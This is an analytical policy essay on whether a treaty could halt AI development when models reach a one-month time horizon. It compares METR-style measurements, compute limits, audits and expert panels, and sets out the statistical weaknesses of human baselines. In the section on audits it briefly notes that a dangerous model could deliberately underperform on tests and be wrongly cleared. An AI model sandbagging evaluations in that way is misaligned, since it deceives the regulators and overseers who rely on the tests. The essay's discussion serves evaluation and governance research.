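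The curve describes averages, however. On single tasks, scores stay flat for hours and then jump, and the fit improves steadily as the average includes more tasks. *EdgeBench* also ran 80 tasks for 28 hours and 18 tasks for 72 hours, and the same kind of curve fitted those results. But fitting a curve to a finished run is easier than forecasting it, and the paper's forecast covered less than one doubling of running time. *EdgeBench* also scores tasks on a continuous scale, so a month-long human task would need a pass mark before anyone could calculate a time horizon from it.

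### What "long-horizon" means in these tests

Researchers use the word "horizon" to mean different things, which causes confusion. METR measures time horizons in hours of human work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it takes to complete. Other researchers mean the number of stages that depend on one another, the amount of text the model has to keep track of, or how long the agent runs. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents run online shops for a simulated year, which takes them a few thousand steps.

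| Test | What its length refers to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| METR's January 2026 suite | Human working time | Up to 30 hours |
| MirrorCode | Estimated human working time | Weeks to months for the hardest programs |
| *EdgeBench* | Agent running time | 12 hours, with some runs of 28 or 72 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Agent running time | 90 minutes, or three hours in version 2.0 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Simulated time | 365 days |

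A treaty that referred only to "long-horizon tasks" could therefore mean tasks of almost any length from 90 minutes to a year. Agent running time is a particularly poor substitute for human time, because it depends on the speed of the computers running the model. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, the slowest model took six times as long per step as the fastest. A company could meet or exceed a limit on running time by changing its hardware.

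Long runs are not always cheap, either. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $397 per task in that suite, or about $30,600 for all 77, and a little over half of all models' spending went on the third hour. The cost per hour rises because the agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. (The estimate uses list prices and leaves out discounts for repeated text, so the true figure is probably lower.)

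### The expenditure horizon

METR's own cheaper proposal measures money instead of time. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly. They then run short of ideas while people keep improving the result at a steadier rate, so people make more progress on larger budgets.

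The method needs a problem on which progress is gradual and easy to check, and METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants must train the model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight graphics chips in as little time as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To draw the human line, METR added up the hours its two contributors recalled spending on the six records. The total was 142 hours for a 9.8% gain, or 14.5 hours per one-percent speedup. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave ten hours per one percent. On the six records, the contributors' figures were 1.58 times the AI's, so METR multiplied the ten hours by 1.58 to get about 16. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

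Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days on AI usage and computing. METR reran the improvements they claimed, because training times vary by chance and some of the gains were only noise. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. A person would be expected to gain 1.3% for $3,300 (3,300 / 2,500), about the same as Opus 4.8 gained with that budget. Opus 4.8 finished with a gain of about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should have produced 4%.

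At $150 an hour, a month of work costs about $25,000, so a treaty could set its trigger at an expenditure horizon of $25,000. Opus 4.8 would have reached about an eighth of that limit. Three $25,000 runs on each of ten problems would cost $750,000, far less than the $5 million or more for a timed suite of month-long tasks. However, the treaty body would have to pay the $750,000 again for every model. METR finds it awkward to convert spending into time, because computing made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs and has no obvious equivalent in working hours.

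A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher figure:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $60 an hour, 16 hours of work cost just under $1,000. So a country where engineers earn $60 could calculate a horizon of about $120 from the same runs, while one where they earn $150 calculated $3,300. The parties would have to write a standard wage into the treaty and agree on what counts as work. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest in general, and METR left those hours out. They come to 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for the six.

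METR thinks such changes affect the comparison between models less than they affect the dollar amounts. That seems right, but a treaty trigger requires the dollar amounts.

The experiment is also small. The speedrun's maintainer said about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to adopt, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Some evidence suggests they would do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers a different version of the contest, credits Fable 5 with 82% on the company's own measure of progress and Opus 4.8 with 39%.

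In April, METR (2026) had argued that public contests like this one are especially useful when the task resembles real AI research. Training even a very small language model clearly does. But agents were still adding a percent or so on this problem, while a halt is meant to catch systems that could take over the work. Once agents do better than people at every budget, the lines no longer cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across AI research, the research would be automated by many definitions. A treaty could be triggered when the lines stop crossing, but that would probably be too late for a government that fears automated research.

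### Extending results from shorter tasks

The cheapest method is to skip the long tasks altogether. A treaty body could measure how often a model completes a day's work and calculate its chance of completing a month's. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, set out the simplest calculation, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage:

P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

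Here q_i is the chance that the model completes stage i when the earlier stages are done correctly. A model that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. A working month has about 21 days, so a model would need to succeed at about 97% of day-long stages to have a 50% chance of completing a month-long task. If it succeeded at 90% of them, its chance would be 11%.

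Small errors in the daily rate therefore become large errors over a month. If a model succeeded at 95 of 100 day-long stages, its true daily rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which puts its chance of succeeding for a whole month between 9% and 65%. More trials would narrow this range, and day-long trials are cheap.

More trials wouldn't help if the stages affect one another, and there is good evidence that they do. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark on which reported scores are around 80% or higher when agents start each milestone from a clean copy of the project. When agents have to continue from their own earlier work, the best score is 38%. On ChainSWE, another benchmark, the share of bugs fixed fell from 59% to 37% when agents inherited their own previous changes. Presumably their earlier mistakes make later work harder. Multiplying success rates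 from clean starts would therefore overestimate a model's capability, and the halt would come too early.

Peng and colleagues propose measuring the gap as the natural logarithm of the expected success rate divided by the observed one, which they call the horizon residual. If an agent repairs single faults 80% of the time, it should complete four repairs in a row 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41. A treaty body could measure the residual on projects of two, four and eight days and extrapolate to 21 days. That would be better than assuming no gap, though the 21-day figure would still be a guess. The residual can also be negative, because agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. In that case the simple calculation would underestimate the agents, and the halt would come too late.

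Another approach is to extrapolate from past growth in horizons. After METR's January update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a line of models would reach one working month in about 12 months at the faster rate and about 26 months at the slower one. The trend also describes the best models in general and doesn't show whether a particular company's new model has crossed the limit, so a halt based on it would in effect be a halt on a fixed date.

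A general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, would at least apply to a particular model. The treaty body would fit a line to past models' index scores and measured time horizons, then use it to estimate a new model's horizon from its score. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this might lose little, because time horizons may add little information to ordinary benchmark accuracy. It also notes that in 2025 METR's data had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, on publicly known topics, so a company could raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar work, even by accident.

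If the post is right, an index is a good substitute for a time horizon, but governments would then learn little from "one month" beyond the score itself. The line relating the index to the horizon is also less informative than it looks, because both have risen steadily for years, and any two quantities that rise steadily will appear to predict each other. To estimate week- and month-long horizons, the line would have to hold beyond 16 hours, where METR's older suite could no longer measure horizons reliably.

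To accept an extrapolated month-long time horizon as grounds for a halt, a treaty body would have to believe that no new obstacle appears between the longest tasks models have completed and a month of work, that the fitted curve holds beyond the data, and that companies have not raised their scores on short tasks through training that doesn't carry over to long ones. All three may be true, but the government with the most to lose from a halt could reject any of them, and nobody could show it a model completing a month-long task.

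Extrapolation is much easier to defend as a screen. An index score above an agreed level, or a high success rate on day-long tasks, could require a company to submit its model to a full test on longer work. A mistake would waste a few weeks of testing and perhaps $100,000, but no government would have to halt anything based on an extrapolation.

The longer tasks could involve rebuilding existing programs, with a small number of human baselines to check the time estimates. If six engineers rebuilt each of four MirrorCode-like programs that experts estimated would take about a month, the 24 attempts would cost $600,000 in wages at $150 an hour. If the engineers took twice as long as the experts estimated, the treaty body could double its estimates for the rest of the suite. With 24 engineers working at once, the check could be finished within a month or two, before a fully timed suite was ready.

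## The case against resting a halt on long test tasks

Examiners can test only a model that already exists, whether they time people on long tasks or estimate the times. If a model that can do a month of research is itself dangerous, a halt that waits for the test result comes too late. Other critics think such tests exaggerate what models can do, so a halt based on them could come too early.

### Limiting computing power instead

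The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at everything. In the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, MIRI argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the computing used to train a model, without waiting for a test.

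The treaty would measure computing in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to give the treaty body access to their code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

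These limits are low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run at the upper limit at around a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as that limit allows. To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored sites. A cluster of 16 could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

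MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Before training, they can calculate how much computing it will use, and inspectors can check the amount by monitoring the chips. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

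Nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous, or how much computing it takes to reach that level. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. A one-month time horizon doesn't remove the uncertainty, because nobody has shown that danger begins there. On the curve that fits METR's data, a model with a one-week horizon completes about 23% of month-long tasks. At the recent pace, its successors would need seven or eight months to reach 50%. In the meantime, a company could run many copies on the same project and keep the successes, provided it could recognize them.

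Stopping too late would also make a halt harder to enforce. The draft treaty mainly controls training, which takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI plan. A model that could automate AI research would be a particular problem because it might find training methods efficient enough to get around the limits on computing. METR's assessment that the pace of progress inside Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that this is a realistic concern. Meanwhile, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret data centers.

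### What a compute limit misses

As training methods improve, governments can infer less about a model's abilities from the amount of computing used to train it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's governance team suggested in a December 2025 analysis that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might fall by a factor of 60 each year.

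The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take to match a model that needs 10^24 operations at the start of the agreement. It assumes the agreement does not slow progress in methods.

| Time since the start | Threefold progress a year | Sixtyfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 730 days | 730 days |
| One year | 243 days | 12 days |
| Two years | 81 days | 5 hours |

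At the faster rate, the limit would last barely a year. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Its backers think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher with a new idea is much harder to find than a chip cluster, and a single idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

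Nor does anyone know where to set a compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest, while a working year is 50 times as long as a working week. Compute is easy to measure, but a limit on it is at least as arbitrary as a one-month horizon.

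A limit also gets weaker as countries acquire more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between two countries that can each cheat in secret. As computing grows, a cheater catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain cooperation for about 19 months, or about 32 if they also do matched, verified safety research and halve the cost of monitoring. A halt triggered by a test would presumably weaken in the same way. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could partly remedy this by agreeing to cap the number of AI chips made each year.

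Deadlock is another risk. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries would form an executive council in which either can veto a change to the limits. If 10^24 operations proved too high, the head of the treaty body could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Even then, the existing ban would stay in force, whereas companies would be free to train during a deadlock over a test result. Drafters can choose what happens when nobody decides. The version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets a developer start a monitored run if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days, though the body can ask for more time.

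Long tasks would still have a use under the MIRI plan. The treaty body could test any model from a declared run and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. It could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. A month-long task would suit both purposes, and a poor score wouldn't entitle anyone to train a larger model.

### A compute threshold with audits

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives tests a larger role. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a compute threshold above which developers could continue only under supervision. They call the threshold an "initial filter", to be set by the national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable,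 the government concerned would have to pause the work. Separate audits would cover the developer's security and management.

Testing a model during development partly answers MIRI's objection that test results come too late, but long tasks are poorly suited to this. A half-trained model often can't yet work as an agent, so it may fail a month-long task that the finished version would pass. The examiners would also need a week or two to run the tests and look for cheating, and the results would be out of date unless the developer stopped training in the meantime.

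Scholefield and colleagues don't claim that tests can show a model to be safe. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations can't currently serve as a certificate of safety. They also relay researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon.

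If Righetti is right, month-long tasks would be better for ruling out dangerous capabilities than for establishing them. A model that fails them all, despite a serious effort to get its best performance, is unlikely to be able to run a long research project alone. Passing them would show only that a model needs closer examination. The tasks would fail at ruling out danger if a dangerous model deliberately underperformed, because it would be wrongly cleared.

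Righetti's remedy is to start from evidence that would unambiguously persuade policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with AI help, and then design practical tests that come close to that evidence. Long tasks suit this approach because it would be hard to dismiss a model that completed, in front of observers, a project that took an engineer a month.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a stricter proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which would require developers to prove that their models are safe. A missing or saturated task suite would then stop development, rather than let it continue as it would under a one-month trigger. But Miotti and Wasil concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so regulators might have to settle for broader risk assessments.

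The conditional treaty doesn't say what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

### Leaving the decision to a panel

Governments could ask experts to decide when a halt should begin, instead of writing a test score into a treaty. A note published by Forethought, a research organization, proposes that a panel of leading experts declare the start of what its author calls the intelligence explosion, a period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress. The panel would consider benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators, but would not be bound by them.

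The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the declaration. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

Under the proposal, the declaration would come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before one country is far more powerful than the rest. It would also come late enough for politicians to see that the change is near and for AI to help with the deliberations. A formal declaration would turn a gradual process into a single event, which is meant to make it easier for politicians to act and for the public to rally. It would also give think tanks a reason to prepare for the convention.

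The plan requires relatively little of the United States. The best guess in the plan is that the leading country will be more than a month ahead of its rivals, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. A false alarm would delay progress by a month, so the panel could act on weaker evidence than it would need for a halt of several decades.

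The note doesn't explain why experts should have the last word, but METR's November results suggest a reason. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". In the same update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A rule based on month-long coding tasks would not account for that result, but a panel could weigh it against the gains in coding and consider which kind of ability matters for automating research.

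A panel can also deadlock. Suppose the United States and China each appoint six of its 12 members, and a declaration needs eight votes. Either country's appointees could block it. Under a simple majority, seven votes would be enough, so one member who voted with the other country's appointees could stop AI companies in both countries. Both governments would probably choose members who wouldn't do that. AI companies could also influence the panel, since many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for them or own their shares.

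Delay is also a problem. If the panel spent three months arguing, horizons would grow by almost 80% at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The author recognizes that a convention might start too late if progress were very fast. The author suggests scheduling the pause to begin as soon as the panel makes its declaration, but that wouldn't shorten the panel's argument.

A reader of the note raised two further problems. The panel might wrongly declare an explosion because a benchmark had reached some level, or everyone might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the harm from gradual progress. Long tasks could reduce the second problem if the panel had to meet and publish its reasons when a model first completed a month-long task, though the experts would still make the decision.

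### Critics who would discard the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten people's lives. If he is right, the measure can't justify a halt of any length. He doesn't propose a different trigger.

Part of his case is that the tasks are unlike real work, as METR acknowledges. Few involve limited resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. None involves working with other people or AI agents, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. When METR's researchers split the tasks by how closely they resembled messy real jobs, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That was in their 2025 paper, when the best horizon was about an hour, and newer models would certainly do better. But Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records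 indicates that test tasks still differ from real work.

Models may also have been trained on some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main source of longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public instructions.

Witkin's most serious objections concern the people METR timed. He objects that the sample was small and drawn from METR's own contacts, and that METR paid people by the hour, which he considers a reason to work slowly. METR did offer the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time. Suppose the rate is $80 and the average is ten hours. An extra hour earns $80 and the bonus is $800, so working an hour longer pays unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. The bonus therefore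 discourages slow work mainly among people with a good chance of winning it. A fixed fee for each completed task would avoid the problem.

Witkin also relies on the 5- to 18-fold gap in speed between METR's staff and its contractors. If experts are that much faster on the long tasks, models are less capable than their horizons imply. Witkin expects expertise to save more time on long tasks than on short ones, so he rejects the usual reply that such an error moves every point on the graph equally and leaves the trend unchanged.

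We can estimate the size of this effect from Lee's horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the table, we assume that the four-minute figure is right and that experts would need less than 12 hours, then extend the resulting trend to a working month.

| Experts' speed on long tasks, relative to METR's contractors | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
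|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 12 hours | 4.7 months | August 2027 |
| 5 times faster | 2.4 hours | 6.8 months | Mid-2029 |
| 18 times faster | 40 minutes | 10.5 months | Early 2033 |

Horizons still grow exponentially even in the last row, which supports the two readers who told Witkin that the trend is informative whatever the exact hours are. But a treaty trigger depends on the hours. The date of a halt would move by more than five years according to whose working speed the parties chose, so Witkin's objection is stronger against a trigger than against the graph he criticized.

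Statistical noise adds to the uncertainty. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, notes that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. A METR (2026) note on the measure's limits puts the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. It adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

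Witkin advises researchers to look for better information and doesn't suggest a lesser role for the measure. But most of his objections wouldn't apply to one possible use. If governments limited training to 10^24 operations, they could give the same long tasks every few months to the best new model within the limit. A rising success rate would suggest that training methods were improving despite the research ban, even if nobody knew exactly how long the tasks take people. Without such a test, the treaty body would be much less likely to notice the improvement.

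## How well a task's human duration is known when few people have done it

A halt at a one-month horizon requires knowing how long people need for the test tasks, because the horizon is defined by human completion time. In METR's January 2026 suite, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had human baselines. Inspectors who only want to know whether training methods are improving don't need human durations, because they can give the same long tasks to each new model and compare the results.

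Supporters of timing see this as a reason to pay for more baselines. Supporters of cheaper methods reply that estimates are good enough if their errors cancel out. Some errors do cancel, but others bias every task's estimate in the same direction, and timing more people of the same kind wouldn't remove those.

### Where the lengths come from

Few people have attempted even the tasks that have been timed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that about four people typically attempted each task. METR uses only the successful times, and about half of the attempts at its longer tasks succeed, so the estimated length of a typical long task depends on about two people. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable time, for instance because too few people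 succeeded, and used an expert's value instead, compared with about 12% in its 2025 suite.

For RE-Bench's open-ended research problems, Kwa and colleagues instead assigned every problem a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. A treaty body could do the same for a month-long task by having people work for 167 hours and recording how far they got. Nobody would then fail for being slow, but the uncertainty would move into the pass mark. If people's results barely improve in the last week of the month, a tiny difference in the mark would correspond to a week of human work.

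The remaining lengths are estimates, made by experts or inferred from records such as test runs. Such estimates may be unreliable. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of open-source software repairs with task lengths guessed by annotators. For models released in 2024, horizons on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that the annotators pictured a maintainer who already knew the code, and so underestimated how long outsiders would take, especially on the easier repairs.

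Suppose, for example, that a repair labeled as five minutes takes an outsider 15, while a repair labeled as an hour does take an hour. Models that progress from the easier repair to the harder one would seem to have improved twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, when they had improved only fourfold, or two doublings. Errors that depend on a task's length therefore distort the measured trend as well as the measured level.

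Estimates from records of past work can also be wrong because they easily miss time spent on failed ideas. When METR asked two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun how long their improvements had taken, most of the time had gone into ideas that failed, The Decoder notes. Such ideas leave little trace in finished code. A month-long project can include many more of them than a 20-hour one, so estimates from records would probably be too short, and a halt based on them would come late.

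Defenders of METR's trend often point out that other benchmarks show a similar trend. In a reply to readers on Transformer, the site that published his critique, Witkin objected that many of those benchmarks also use annotators' guesses instead of measured times. He is right that this weakens the agreement between benchmarks as evidence, because annotators who share a bias will make similar errors.

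METR's November 2026 update has an appendix titled "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", so Kinniment and colleagues evidently used both estimates and timings. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, but it also says that people were timed completing METR's tasks. Both descriptions could be right if METR timed people on the shorter tasks and estimated how long the longest would take. If so, Faisal's second-hand claim that GPT-6 Astra can do a working week's task rests partly on estimated durations.

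Tasks with both an estimated and a measured time are the most informative for a treaty body. If experts estimated 10 hours for tasks that took people 15, the body could multiply their other estimates by 1.5. This assumes that experts misjudge month-long tasks by the same proportion as day-long ones, which the SWE-bench result gives reason to doubt.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. To get its error ranges, METR recalculates the result 10,000 times with randomly redrawn task families, tasks and model runs, but doesn't vary the human times. In a reanalysis posted on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler varied them too, to account for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed.

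The error ranges widened by 14%. Lee reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and widening it by 14% on a logarithmic scale gives about 4 to 79 hours. The added uncertainty is small because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel, as when a slow person makes one task look too long and a fast person makes another look too short.

The 2.3-fold shift comes from assuming instead that all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. If every task takes 2.3 times its labeled time, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and averaging over tasks won't reveal the error. The doubling time hardly changes, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues had already said, for a similar reason, that they trusted the slope of their trend more than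 any one model's horizon.

This is one forum post, and its writer says AI wrote practically all the code. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the broad pattern, which follows from the arithmetic. The code is public, so METR or a skeptical government could check it.

### People who give up

Estimating a task's length only from successful attempts does no harm if people fail for reasons unrelated to time, such as a broken server, but it makes the estimate much too short if they fail because they are slow.

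Suppose that people's times for a task have a median of M hours, and that about one person in six needs more than 2.3 times the median, while another one in six needs less than the median divided by 2.3. (This is the spread that ErnestScribbler's figure implies, if it refers to one standard deviation.) Everyone stops at the same deadline, by which time a share F of them have finished. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the geometric mean of the finishers' times is

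recorded length = M · exp(−s · φ(z) / F)

Here s is the spread, ln 2.3 = 0.83. The deadline lies z standard deviations from the median, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. When half the people finish, the deadline is the median, so z = 0 and φ(z) = 0.40. The exponent is then −0.83 × 0.40 / 0.5, or about −0.66, so the recorded length is 51% of the true median.

| Share who finish | Recorded length of a task with a true median of 167 hours |
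|---|---|
| 95% | 153 hours |
| 50% | 86 hours |
| 25% | 58 hours |

The top two rows roughly match METR's experience. In the 2025 study, 95% of attempts (236 of 249) at the tasks of a few seconds succeeded, compared with 51% at the longer ones. This kind of error would barely affect the short tasks and would be largest on the long ones, the only ones a one-month trigger uses.

ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That is between no error and the near-doubling in the middle row, which suggests that some people fail because they are slow and others for unrelated reasons. Even 28% is larger than METR's (2026) March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. More people would probably give up on month-long tasks. If only a quarter finished and the others failed only because they ran out of time, the tasks would take almost three times as long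 as their labels. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the halt would then come five and a half months late.

Survival analysis, which counts people who quit as needing longer than they spent, would correct much of this. But it assumes that people who stop at 100 hours would have finished about as fast as those still working. On a hard project, people usually stop because they are stuck, so the corrected length would probably still be too short. Organizers could record when each person stopped and why. If someone lost access to the graphics chips, that shows only that they needed more than the hours they had worked, while running out of ideas after three weeks is evidence that the task is longer than it looks.

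### Whose hours count

Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which may make them faster than the average professional. They were also outsiders to the tasks they attempted, which makes them much slower than someone who works on the same code every day. According to Naam, METR knew that an expert in a task's field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose hours it measures.

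Some evidence favors using outsiders' hours. Kwa and colleagues gave models the internal coding jobs on which contractors had been much slower than METR's staff. The models did worse than the staff's times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. So, at least in this small set, the relationship between contractors' hours and the models' success was about the same on real jobs as on METR's test tasks. Outsiders' hours are also more practical for a new test task, because nobody has spent years maintaining it.

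The choice of human baseline also matters outside software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's calculation to a website's mathematical puzzles, which people solve by programming. The study treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark only, because they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the number of attempts each model made.

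How much uncertainty in the human baseline matters depends on what the estimate is for. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with people's own success rate at each task length, instead of a fixed 50% success rate. Its writer agreed with a reader that the horizons were "quite sensitive" to the human baseline, but a stronger baseline moved the projected date at which models would match people only from early to late 2026. Most forecasters would accept an error of eight or nine months, but it would be too large for a halt agreement, because horizons grow about fivefold in that time at the recent pace.

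Another problem is that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks. METR matches people to tasks by hand, and it would make sense to give the hardest tasks to people who might finish them. ErnestScribbler calls this the one bias the reanalysis couldn't test, says it could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Suppose that the people who did the one-hour tasks worked at an ordinary speed, while those who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as ordinary professionals. Ordinary professionals would then need 32 hours for the longer tasks. If models went from one hour to 16 on METR's scale in 16 months, that would appear to be four doublings of four months each, but in ordinary professionals' hours it would be five doublings of 3.2 months each. A halt set at one month of the faster group's time would begin only when models could do work that takes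 ordinary professionals two months.

Witkin makes the opposite complaint about experts. He thinks METR's people were too slow, especially on long tasks, so models are less capable than their horizons suggest. Both complaints could be correct, because they compare METR's people with different groups. The treaty would have to name the group whose working time defines a month-long task, for example software engineers with five years' experience who have never seen the project, before anyone could say that a measured time was wrong.

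### When a tenfold longer task is barely harder

Suppose that the human times were perfect. A trigger stated in hours would still assume that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by estimating each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' results. Their main statistical model gives the chance that a model completes a task as

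p = σ(α − β · θ), with θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. The function f converts the human time t into difficulty. The other two terms allow for families of similar tasks and for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length. METR's usual method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to curve and require only that it never decreases as t increases.

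The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a three-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

To check that the bend was real, the researchers repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the models' results on the omitted tasks. The bent curve was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's error range. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the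 finding barely changes current estimates.

Errors in the human times might produce part of the flat stretch, since mislabeled lengths weaken the measured link between length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian can't rule this out because they assume that the times are accurate. But the stretch covers a 15-fold range of task lengths, and two timings per task would typically leave an error of less than twofold, too small to hide a steady rise in difficulty over the whole range.

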